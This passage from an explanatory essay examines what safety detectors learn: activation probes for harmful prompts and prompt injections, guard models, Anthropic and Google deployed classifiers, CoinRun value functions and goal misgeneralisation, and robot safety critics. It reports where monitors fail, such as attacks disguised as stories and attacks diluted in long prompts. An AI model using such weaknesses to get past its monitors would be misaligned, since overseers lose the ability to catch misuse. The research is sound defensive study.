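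The rewording experiment needs a control, though, because all the reworded sentences were harmless and the probes had already flagged few prompts of any kind from unfamiliar sources. If GPT-4o's style lowered every score, the probes would have classed reworded bomb requests as harmless too. The rewrites were also oddly worded, because GPT-4o's instructions asked for similar-sounding replacements, such as "lauder clothes" for "launder money". But odd wording can hardly explain why the probes treated most of the harmless rewrites as harmful. Sentences with the same structure had nearly always been harmful in the training data, which gave the probes little basis for separating structure from content.

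Wang and colleagues also asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were safe. The models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, so they could evidently recognise these harmful requests. But a model may work out the answer only when asked, so this doesn't establish that the vector used by the probe already contained it. The datasets also had no harmless prompts designed to sound harmful, which would have been a harder test.

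### Is the threshold wrong, or the ranking?

Each new test set in the table contains only one class. Accuracy on HarmBench is therefore the share of prompts that score above the threshold, which does not show whether harmful prompts still score higher than harmless ones. Suppose a probe gives harmful training prompts a score of 3 and harmless ones −3, with the threshold at zero. If harmful prompts in new data score −1 and harmless ones −5, accuracy on the harmful prompts is 0%, but lowering the threshold to −3 would classify both groups correctly. If the harmless prompts scored −0.5 instead, accuracy on the harmful prompts would still be 0%, and any threshold low enough to flag them would also flag the harmless ones.

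The published percentages limit the possible AUC only loosely. Let t be the share of harmful prompts flagged and f the share of harmless ones. In a random pair with one prompt of each kind, the harmful prompt must have the higher score if the probe flags it and not the other, which happens in t(1 − f) of pairs. It must have the lower score in f(1 − t) of pairs. In all other pairs both prompts are on the same side of the threshold, and either could have scored higher. So

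t(1 − f) ≤ AUC ≤ 1 − f(1 − t)

One of the probes on Google's Gemma 3 flagged none of HarmBench and 10.2% of Dolly. Given those rates, its AUC on the two sets could be anything from 0 to 0.90.

A misplaced threshold probably does not fully explain this. For nine of the fourteen combinations of model and training data, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of the harmful HarmBench prompts. That should not happen at any threshold if harmful prompts generally score higher, so some of those probes had probably lost much of their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

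### Prompts with the same alarming words

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) tested probes on XSTest, whose prompts should be difficult for a keyword filter. XSTest contains 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that use the same alarming words. For example, a harmless prompt about killing a Python process has a harmful counterpart about killing a person. Tsatsos trained logistic-regression probes on four language models, using the average vector of the last eight tokens, and measured AUC. Each test held out a whole type of harmless prompt together with its harmful counterparts, so the probes could not learn from other examples of that type.

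The study also included text-only baselines, which were classifiers of the same kind that used word or character counts instead of the model's vectors. A probe has to beat these baselines to provide evidence that it detects more than the wording. The best baseline, which counted sequences of three to five characters, had an AUC of 0.728. The probes scored between 0.878 and 0.931, which is 0.15 to 0.20 higher.

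Tsatsos then trained the probes on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench, an independent collection of 655 harmful prompts and 1,319 harmless prompts that sound harmful. The probes' AUCs fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, compared with 0.640 for the text-only classifier. At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the harmful prompts, 29% to 42% of the harmless ones that sound harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of the false alarms may be disputable.

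These probes therefore detected something beyond individual words, but they also reacted to the appearance of harm. This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' results, partly because the training data differed. They trained on harmful and harmless prompts from separate datasets, where phrasing almost determined the label. In XSTest, the alarming words appear in both classes, so a probe that relied on them alone would do poorly even on its training prompts.

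The results also depend on the measure. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of harmful XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of harmful OR-Bench prompts. Those figures alone would have looked like the collapse that Wang and colleagues found, but the same probes still ranked the OR-Bench prompts better than chance.

Changing the language model can have a similar effect. Tsatsos applied each probe without retraining to a version of its model that another developer had distilled by training it further on text written by a stronger reasoning model. The probes ranked prompts about as well as before, with AUC on OR-Bench changing by between −0.015 and +0.042. But their thresholds transferred much less well, and the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

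Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, found that their probe did no better on average than word counts on unfamiliar data. They built the probe for a small Llama model from roughly ten labelled pairs in each of several collections, covering unsafe requests and answers as well as breaches of regulations. When they held out each of eleven collections in turn, the probe and a word-count classifier both had a mean AUC of 0.728. Their scores differed widely on some collections. On a set of regulatory cases, the probe scored 0.783 and the word-count classifier 0.523, but on a set of legal questions, the probe scored 0.549 and the classifier 0.865.

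Even the probe's success on the regulatory cases is questionable. Each case combines a scenario with a rule, such as one requiring a company to delete personal data within 90 days. The rule determines whether the scenario is a violation, but deleting or replacing it did not change the probe's accuracy. The probe had learned which scenarios usually accompany violations. Sadhu and colleagues got the same result with every guard model they tested, including one that could correctly cite the relevant rule.

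### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Most developers have many datasets rather than two, and might hope that the peculiarities of each will average out. Fomin tested this in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), using 18 public datasets containing about 105,000 prompts. The prompts included harmful requests, prompt injections, jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) and harmless material such as business emails.

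Fomin tested probes in two ways. Ordinary cross-validation randomly divides all the prompts into five parts, trains a probe on four and tests it on the fifth. Leave-one-dataset-out testing trains a probe on all the datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. For Llama 3.1, AUC fell from 0.996 under cross-validation to 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing, which means the share of wrongly ranked pairs rose from 0.4% to 8.8%. One of Google's Gemma models and two of Alibaba's Qwen models lost between 8.0 and 16.5 points.

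The probes' performance varied widely across the held-out datasets. The Llama probe detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, where malicious instructions arrive through a software tool, but only 42.8% of the HarmBench requests. A probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none of the InjecAgent attacks, although its cross-validation AUC was 0.998.

One reason for the gap is that a prompt's dataset is easy to recognise from the model's representation. A classifier identified the dataset with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a probe can classify these prompts correctly just by recognising their source, as with the COVID-19 detectors. On five datasets with a reasonable mix of both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the probe had not trained on the dataset being tested, so one-class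 datasets do not explain the whole gap.

The pooled AUC of 0.912 also reflects both threshold differences between datasets and ranking errors within them. A different probe scores each held-out dataset, so if one probe's scores are lower overall, its harmful prompts can score below another probe's harmless ones. Fomin found that the best threshold, expressed as a probability of attack, ranged from 0.01 on some datasets to 0.73 on another. Threshold differences don't affect AUC within a single dataset, but AUC within the mixed datasets still ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the probes ranked prompts poorly on some of them.

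### How much of a weight depends on one dataset

Fomin next tried to identify the features responsible. The individual numbers in a model's vector rarely have a clear meaning, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the vector into a much longer list with only a few active entries. Each entry is a feature, and people can read the texts that activate it most strongly. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 has 131,072 features, of which about 47 are active for a typical token.

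A probe trained on these features gives each one a weight. Fomin retrained the probe without each dataset in turn and calculated every feature's retention:

r_j = min over i of (w_j without dataset i ÷ w_j with all datasets)

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 when the probe trains on three datasets. Retraining with each dataset left out in turn gives weights of 1.9, 2.1 and 1.8. The ratios to the original weight are 0.95, 1.05 and 0.90, and the retention is the lowest of these, 0.90. A second feature also starts at 2.0, but its weights become 2.1, 1.9 and 0.2. Its retention is 0.10, because nearly all its weight depended on the third dataset. If the last weight were −0.4, the retention would be −0.20, which would mean that the probe treated the feature as a sign of danger only when the third dataset was in its training data.

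Fomin classed features with retention below 0.5 as shortcuts. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 28% were shortcuts for Llama 3.1 and 44% for Gemma 3. The cut-off is arbitrary, and the Llama figure would be 14% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 56% with 0.7. Six of the fourteen Llama shortcuts were much more active on malicious prompts than on harmless ones overall, so a developer who checked only that difference would have thought them reliable.

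Low retention shows that a feature depends on a particular dataset, but the feature may not be a proxy. If only one dataset contains a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects the attack will lose weight when that dataset is missing. A proxy that appears in many datasets, such as harmful requests being phrased as commands and harmless ones as questions, can have high retention and pass this test, just as a chest drain can remain a useful cue at a new hospital.

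Deleting the fourteen shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its average AUC on mixed datasets by only 0.001, apparently because other features carried similar information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features caused the gap. Seven standard remedies, including giving small datasets more weight and penalising the probe for using information that identifies the dataset, changed accuracy on held-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points. The worst result came from removing the 16 directions in the representation that best identified the datasets. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect, which suggests that some information about a prompt's source overlaps with information about its danger. The proof by He and colleagues about hospitals and diagnoses gives reason to expect this overlap wherever source and danger tend to occur together.

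The held-out probe was still useful. With the threshold set so that both systems flagged 3.0% of harmless prompts, it caught 60.4% of indirect prompt injections, compared with 27.4% for the guard model Llama Guard 3. On plain harmful requests, which are Llama Guard's speciality, it caught 63.9% and Llama Guard caught 97.4%.

### Harmfulness and the decision to refuse

The model's readiness to refuse is another proxy in the representation, along with phrasing and source. It accompanies harm in most data because developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A probe that relied on it would miss the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the ones that most need an outside check. Sepsis models that rely on doctors' suspicions have the same weakness.

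*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) showed that models can encode refusal as a single direction, meaning a fixed change to the vector a model computes for a prompt. Researchers can estimate a direction by subtracting the average vector for one group of prompts from the average for another. They can then add it to the vector for a new prompt, which is called steering. Steering with the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Some researchers assumed that this direction also represented harmfulness.

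Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found that models represent whether an instruction is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They compared vectors at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that tell the model to begin its answer. At the earlier position, harmful instructions that the model accepted resembled other harmful instructions, and harmless instructions that it refused resembled other harmless ones. At the later position, the accepted instructions resembled other accepted ones, and the refused instructions resembled other refused ones.

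Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless instructions, so steering alone could not distinguish the two. Zhao and colleagues therefore appended a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The correct answer for a harmless instruction is "No", and a tendency to refuse would also make that answer more likely. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy because it shows that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement of harm.

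Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness information to build a detector called Latent Guard. It was right 75% of the time on harmful requests that used persuasion to get past Qwen2's safety training, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The signal also remained largely unchanged after they retrained models to accept harmful instructions. But they estimated the harmfulness direction from example prompts too, so it may include some of the phrasing that typically accompanies harmful requests. A test with harmless rewrites like those of Wang and colleagues would show how much of that phrasing it includes.

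The choice of token could partly explain the uneven results of other probes. When Fomin moved the probe on Llama 3.1 from the end of the user's message to the end of the whole prompt, it caught more HarmBench requests (65.0%, up from 42.8%) but fewer malicious emails (29.1%, down from 71.4%). Models often refuse blunt harmful requests but seldom refuse an email with hidden instructions, so the probe at the later position may mainly detect refusal, though Fomin did not test this. The layer probably matters too. *HARC* (2026) found that the two directions in Llama 3.1 were closely linked in the middle layers and most distinct in the late ones.

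### Probes at large laboratories

Most of these studies trained small probes on public datasets. Google and Anthropic have since deployed probes trained on far more varied data, with considerably better results. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Such requests are hard to identify by vocabulary, because defenders and attackers discuss the same weaknesses. The training data therefore included "hard negatives", harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how a famous breach happened.

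The table compares a simple probe, the design the researchers selected for further experiments, and the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash instructed to classify the prompt. The first four rows show false alarms, and the rest show missed attacks.

| Test prompts | Simple probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary harmless prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
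| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Very long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 42.5% | 20.7% |

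The selected probe flagged 6.7% of the harmless security questions and caught more than nine in ten short attacks, which would be hard to do by relying on a few alarming words. Tsatsos's probes flagged a far larger share of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but the test prompts, language models and thresholds were different. Some comparisons within the table are also uncertain because the samples are small. The percentages imply only 149 harmless security questions and 61 harmless conversations, so the gap between 8.2% and 11.5% is two conversations.

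The simple probe fails on long prompts because it averages the scores of all the tokens, so an attack of 50 tokens in a prompt of 900,000 contributes one part in 18,000 of the average. The selected probe calculates a weighted average over each run of ten tokens and uses the highest result. Using a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts, because they contain many runs that could score high by chance. One of the designs flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts.

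Kramár and colleagues chose thresholds on different data from the final tests, so their error rates include some of the threshold problem that AUC hides. Their probes worked fairly well on difficult prompts, but they compared them with other probes and with language models, not with a word-count classifier, so it is unclear how much of that success a text-only baseline could match. Attacks disguised by stories caused far more misses than ordinary attacks, so at least part of the probe's performance depended on how a request was presented.

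Anthropic's system comes closer to such a comparison. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, trained a linear probe and a separate text classifier to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The two together detected more than either did alone. This suggests the probe used information the text classifier missed, although two imperfect detectors can also complement each other because their random errors differ.

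In the finished system, a probe screens all conversations and passes suspicious ones to the combined detector. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the system refused 0.05% of harmless requests during a month of use and added about 1% to the computation. In more than 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts to get past it, testers found one serious weakness. They could disguise their requests however they liked, so a system that depended on obvious vocabulary should have done much worse.

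The low refusal rate is weaker evidence. Very few people ask a chatbot about nerve agents, so a filter that refused every mention of them might also affect only a tiny share of conversations. Developers also sometimes want a filter to react to the topic itself. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company launched one of its models with almost all biology questions blocked because it considered missing misuse worse than frustrating biologists. The classifiers may not have been probes, but the example shows that a filter can rely heavily on a proxy and still perform satisfactorily in use.

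Both laboratories also use language models' explicit judgements. Kramár and colleagues found that passing the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error rate than using the probe or Gemini alone. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's model Claude assess each conversation immediately after responding, much as Wang and colleagues had asked their models directly. At a false-positive rate of 1%, Claude flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labelled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones. The stronger classifier was a language model given instructions, so these figures measure agreement between two models, which could both be reacting to the same harmless phrasing.

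## What a game-playing agent's value function detects

Video games allow unusually direct tests of what a network has learned, because researchers can make a hazard invisible and leave everything else on the screen unchanged. It is hard to remove the harm from a request without also changing its wording. The best-studied example is CoinRun, a platform game from *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). The character starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, which is the only reward. Spinning saws, moving enemies and lava lie in between, and touching any of them ends the level. A program generates each level, so the positions of the obstacles vary.

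In 2020, Jacob Hilton and four colleagues trained an agent on this game for about two billion time steps. Its network had no memory and received one small image at a time. It produced a policy, which gave a probability for each possible action, and a value function, which estimated future reward. The two shared every layer except the last.

Since the coin is the only reward, the value of a state s is

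V(s) = E[0.999^T × C]

where C is 1 if the agent eventually collects the coin and 0 if it doesn't, and T is the number of steps it takes. A saw in the agent's path lowers V because it lowers the chance of finishing. The value function is therefore much like a safety critic with the scale reversed, although nobody labelled anything as dangerous. Distance lowers V as well. An agent that is certain to finish in 100 steps has a value of about 0.90, and so does one that is next to the coin but has a 10% chance of dying first. A network can thus predict value partly by estimating how much of the level remains.

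### From images to features

Hilton and colleagues studied the third of the network's five convolutional layers, which treat the image as a grid. At each grid position, this layer computes 32 numbers, called channels. They first calculated how much each number raised or lowered the value estimate, which is known as attribution. If a is the full list of the layer's numbers and F is the rest of the network, the attribution of the number aᵢ is

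aᵢ × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂aᵢ(αa) dα

In practice, they scaled all the numbers up from zero to their actual size in ten steps and, for each number, added up its share of the change in value over those steps. The attributions sum to F(a) − F(0), so they account for the whole estimate except the fixed baseline, F(0).

This still leaves too many numbers for anyone to inspect, so the researchers put the attributions from a few thousand images into a table M, with a row for every grid position in every image and a column for every channel. Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates M as a product of two much smaller tables, M ≈ W × H. Each row of H is a feature, meaning a fixed mixture of channels, and W records how strongly each feature is present at each position. The method doesn't allow negative entries, so the researchers put the positive and negative attributions in separate rows.

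The researchers named each feature by looking at the image patches that activated it most. One feature responded to saws, one to coins, one to enemies moving left, and one to the agent or an enemy moving right. Coins generally raised the value estimate and enemies lowered it. Saws usually lowered it too, but their attributions sometimes had the wrong sign, and the researchers could only guess why.

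The features helped explain some of the network's mistakes. The value estimate once fell from 94% to 85% because the network mistook the agent itself, which was grey-blue and crouching against a mottled background, for a saw. A real saw was also on the screen, but it had a smaller effect. Another time, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background, next to a wall, looked enough like a coin to raise the estimate from 95% to 98%. Both errors were too brief to change what the agent did.

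### Blinding the agent to saws

A feature's name is only somebody's reading of some pictures, so Hilton and colleagues tested two of the features by removing them. If v is the direction of the saw feature and a is now the list of 32 channels at one grid position, then

a′ = a − [(a · v) / (v · v)] × v

contains everything in a except the part that lies along v. They built this subtraction into the weights of the next layer and left the rest of the network alone. Each feature consisted almost entirely of one channel, so the edit was close to disconnecting one channel out of 32.

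They then ran each version of the agent on 10,000 levels and recorded what killed it. They also ran the original agent on levels with invisible saws.

| Agent and levels | Killed by a saw | By an enemy moving left | By an enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Saw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
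| Original agent, invisible saws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

Removing the saw feature made deaths by saw about 34 times as common and hardly affected other deaths. A general loss of skill would have made every kind of death more common. The enemy edit was nearly as specific, though it also led to extra deaths from enemies moving right, possibly because enemies can change direction.

When saws were invisible, the agent died on them in 32.20% of levels, so removing the feature had about 39% of the effect of making saws invisible. The network must have had other ways of detecting saws. Hilton and colleagues tried to find them by repeating the edit, but couldn't get much beyond 50% of that effect without damaging other abilities. A researcher who removed the feature and saw the agent avoid most saws could easily have concluded that the feature was unimportant. Fomin ran into the same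 difficulty when deleting shortcut features from a probe.

However, deaths measure the policy, and the edit changed a layer that the policy and the value function share. The test therefore shows that the agent's choice of action depended on the saw feature. The attributions and the mistaken saw are the evidence that the value estimate also depended on it.

Hilton later warned about the features' names in a comment on *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures*, a 2021 forum post by jbkjr and Langosco. One of the network's features was labeled "Buzzsaw obstacle or platform", and all the example images that activated it most contained saws. But when Hilton followed the feature through actual play, it often responded to platforms without saws.

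This can easily happen because the top examples show only a feature's strongest responses. Suppose a feature has a strength of 1.0 on a bare platform and 1.2 on a platform with a saw, and one platform in ten has a saw. The strongest examples will all show a saw, yet nine times out of ten the feature is responding to a bare platform. The same problem can affect sparse autoencoder features in language models, if researchers name them from their strongest examples. Checking weak and middling examples too would help. The editing result doesn't depend on the name, because the agent ran into saws when the feature was removed, whatever else the feature responded to.

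### Agents that memorised their levels

Hilton and colleagues also trained agents on small fixed sets of levels. With 100 levels, the value estimate rose smoothly as the agent moved through a level, as though the network had memorised how many steps remained, and the features behind the estimate responded to irrelevant background objects. Because value falls with distance from the end of the level, memorising the remaining steps works very well on levels the network has seen.

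The researchers trained two agents for each number of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's features made sense, based on whether a feature consistently picked out the same kind of object and whether its effect on the value was reasonable. The table averages the two agents, and the last column gives the mean and range of the four ratings.

| Training levels | Training levels completed | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
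|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.97% | 63.0% | 20% (4–53%) |
| 300 | 99.84% | 67.3% | 13% (6–23%) |
| 1,000 | 99.69% | 74.2% | 14% (10–21%) |
| 3,000 | 99.56% | 90.1% | 35% (24–45%) |
| 10,000 | 99.43% | 97.5% | 68% (54–90%) |
| 30,000 | 99.53% | 98.8% | 85% (75–90%) |
| 100,000 | 99.47% | 99.3% | 84% (70–96%) |

The agents trained on 100 levels had the best score on their own levels and the worst on new ones. Interpretable features became common over roughly the same range of training-level counts in which agents began to cope with new levels. To explain this, Hilton and colleagues proposed a "diversity hypothesis", which says that interpretable features tend to arise at a given level of abstraction when, and only when, the training data vary enough at that level. CoinRun varies the arrangement of objects, and the interpretable features were in the layer that located objects. The game has few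 visual patterns and a few simple rules, and the layers that dealt with those were much harder to interpret.

The ratings are weak evidence. For one agent trained on 100 levels, one researcher rated 53% of the features interpretable and the other rated 9%. The raters weren't told how many levels each agent had trained on, but they could partly guess from how smoothly its value estimate rose. They also stopped rating once the trend looked clear, which could exaggerate the trend. Hilton and colleagues called the results illustrative and the hypothesis highly unproven. The completion figures are much firmer because each comes from 10,000 levels.

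*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Raileanu and Fergus, 2021) explains why a value function is particularly likely to memorise. It describes two levels of another game, Ninja, that open with the same arrangement of objects on differently coloured backgrounds. The right move is the same in both, but an agent needs 24 steps to finish one level and 50 to finish the other, so with the discount used in CoinRun their true values are about 0.976 and 0.951. In the opening scene, only the background reveals this difference. Training a network to predict value accurately on 200 levels therefore encourages it to learn the colours, while training it only to choose moves does not.

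Newer measurements are consistent with this. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) compared separate policy and value networks with a shared one, using a collection of generated games that includes CoinRun. The value network's representation contained 35% more information than the shared network's about which training level the agent was in, and the policy network's contained 20% less. A safety critic is trained on the same kind of target as a value function, so it may also tend to memorise.

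Training on varied levels doesn't guarantee that a network learns a separate feature for each object. *How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis from the University of Cape Town, describes an agent with a similar small network, trained on an unlimited supply of levels in Heist. In this game, the agent must collect three keys in order and then a gem. The same channels responded to all four objects at different strengths, and sparse autoencoders did not separate them. Adding one constant to every number in a layer changed the agent's usual first target from the blue key (93% of the time) to the green one (94%). Most of these results come from a single trained agent, but they suggest that blinding a network to one object may be much harder than it was in CoinRun.

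### Moving the coin

In ordinary CoinRun the coin is always at the end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles competently, but generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. Hilton and colleagues' published agent did the same when jbkjr and Langosco tried it. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its skills but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

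Two other groups have repeated the experiment. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) used a different training method, a network with memory and ten separate training runs. Its agents also missed coins in the middle of the level, and they earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible. By contrast, making saws invisible raised deaths from 0.37% to 32.20% of levels. The saw result came from different agents, but the contrast is too large for that to matter much.

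Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested their agent on 50,000 *CoinRun* levels in which the coin had been moved, and it collected the coin in 59.13% of them. A program that only moves or jumps to the right collected it in 55.50%, so most of the coins were evidently on the way. The researchers also show a level in which the agent jumps up and down against the end wall with the coin in plain view behind it, and another in which it stays back from some monsters although a coin is within reach beside them. These are chosen examples, but in the second one the hazard clearly affected the agent's behaviour and the coin did not.

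The value function had a similar fault. Langosco and colleagues took 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels and compared the value estimates with and without a visible coin. The estimate was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Earlier, jbkjr and Langosco had traced the estimate through a single level and found that it rose far more when the end wall appeared than when the coin did, though they thought the coin plausibly had some effect.

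This is hard to reconcile with the coin feature that Hilton and colleagues had found, which raised the value estimate on ordinary levels. Part of the explanation is that coins and long walls appear together at the end of every level, so training does not determine how much each contributes to the estimate. In their toy example, the estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view. The network could add 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or add 3% for the coin and subtract 1% for the wall, with the same result on every training level. The network may also recognise coins only in their usual surroundings. When jbkjr and Langosco repeated the attribution analysis with moved coins, the coin generally received no positive attribution, and no single feature picked out coins regardless of context. Hilton replied that jbkjr and Langosco had used the altered levels to choose the features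 as well as to measure them, so the method might have missed a coin feature that still had some influence. The altered levels also came from a slightly different version of the game.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The agent ran through the wall all 114 times it reached it, even though its value estimate was highest just in front of the wall. An agent acting on that estimate would have stopped there or come back. The policy had apparently learned to move right, and the value function to assign high value to being near the wall, although both used the same convolutional layers. We therefore can't infer what a value function has learned by watching the agent it helped to train.

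### Why the saws and not the coin

Judging by the test with invisible saws, an agent that ignored saws would lose about a third of its levels during training. An agent can hardly keep dodging saws without detecting them. It can ignore the coin without losing anything, however, because running to the end wall collects the coin even if the agent doesn't recognise it.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues proved a general version of this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025). Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, and α is the share of training levels in which an agent can score lower by pursuing the proxy than by pursuing the true goal. An agent that always pursues the proxy then averages at most α below the best possible score. Real training stops short of that score, say within ε of it. If α ≤ ε, training might therefore produce an agent that always pursues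 the proxy. In CoinRun, where the proxy is the end of the level, α is zero.

The theorem shows that training can end with the proxy, but not that it will. Langosco and colleagues provide some evidence on how large α needs to be. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the failures, and more randomisation reduced them further. The proxy was harder to remove in a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the cheese could appear anywhere within a quite large region around that corner.

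An agent can learn a proxy even when the important object moves around, because the proxy can move with it. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes this in Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent follows the ball so closely that its height and the ball's have a correlation of 0.996. An agent trained on the game easily beat this opponent but couldn't return the ball once the researchers hid the opponent from view. Maps of which pixels mattered had highlighted the ball and both paddles, so the agent had seemed to watch what a good player would. The saws in CoinRun were different because the level generator varied their positions and, as far as anyone has found, nothing else on the screen predicted where they were.

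When two features accompany a goal equally often, it is hard to predict which one a network will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Brown and Young trained agents in mazes with coloured shapes, using over 100 different training sequences, and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. What an agent learned to seek in its first stage of training still influenced it after a second stage with a different goal. Which proxy an agent learns thus seems to depend on the images and the agent's training history, as well as on the task.

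The saws varied only in position and always looked much the same, and Hilton and colleagues thought the network was mostly recognising small, memorised arrangements of coloured pixels. Such a detector would probably miss a saw redrawn in another style, and it could respond to a harmless object with similar colours, as the network did to the crouching agent.

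## Robot safety models that miss heat or track episode length

Everything that could kill the CoinRun agent appeared on the screen, but a robot's cameras may not show the danger. A safety critic can only use information that the sensors record and the network retains. Even with perfect sensors, the critic's score depends on both the danger in front of the robot and what the robot will do next.

### Failure under a particular policy

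The critic that Srinivasan and colleagues trained satisfies the equation introduced at the start:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

As before, I(s) is the failure label and γ is the discount. The factor 1 − I(s) removes everything after a failure, so no fall counts twice. E averages over the possible next states s′ and the robot's possible next actions a′, and the robot's policy determines how likely each a′ is. Q is the discounted chance of failure if the robot takes action a now and follows that policy afterwards.

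Suppose a walking robot is about to step onto a narrow beam. Once on the beam, it will cross safely if it places its foot well and fall if it places it badly. With γ = 0.9, the bad placement scores 0.9 and the good one 0, so stepping onto the beam scores 0.81 × p, where p is the chance that the policy places the foot badly. The score is 0.008 for a skilled policy that misplaces the foot 1% of the time and 0.405 for a clumsy one that misplaces it half the time. A critic trained with the skilled policy will therefore give the beam a score near zero, which will be accurate until another controller takes over. Similarly, the pneumonia models predicted low risk for patients with asthma, whose low death rate depended on intensive care.

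A critic can also make the opposite error and rate a cautious action as unsafe. Training data usually include the robot's early, almost random behaviour, and Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a cautious action can look unsafe because reckless ones followed it. They therefore trained the critic on runs in which it was already blocking any action that scored above a threshold, so its predictions apply to a robot with the safety filter on.

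Another type of critic assumes the best possible behaviour from now on. Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *AnySafe*, use a value that, without its discount, is

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′)}

Here z is the network's representation of the current state, z′ is the representation after action a, and ℓ(z) is negative if the state is a failure and positive if it isn't. A negative V means the robot will fail whatever it does, and any other value means some action can still prevent failure. The narrow beam would get a safe score under this definition no matter how clumsy the usual policy was, because a good step exists. The filter has to find that step, so it depends heavily on a learned model of what each action does.

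A critic can also be trained to predict only a short way ahead. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a critic to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up for a fixed number of time steps. Predicting 25 steps ahead, or half a second, worked best. With 50 steps, the critic was harder to train and tended to intervene too often. Falls also become rare as the policy improves, and a critic trained on recent data can get worse at recognizing them. The researchers therefore stored unsafe cases separately and included a fixed share of them in every round of training. Those cases come from less skilled versions of the policy, so including them could bring back some of the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues wanted to avoid.

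### A pan of wax over a hotplate

Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?*, tested a robot arm with a best-case critic on a hazard that is hard to see. The arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate, and the wax had to stay below 72°C. The ordinary controller left the pan where it was, so a safety filter had to take over and lift it in time.

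The arm carried a colour camera and a thermal camera. The researchers trained world models on 180 recorded lifts. A world model is a network that compresses each observation into a representation and predicts how the robot's actions will change it. One model received only colour images, and another received both colour and thermal images. The thermal camera supplied the labels for both, so the colour-only model had correct labels and lacked only the thermal images as input.

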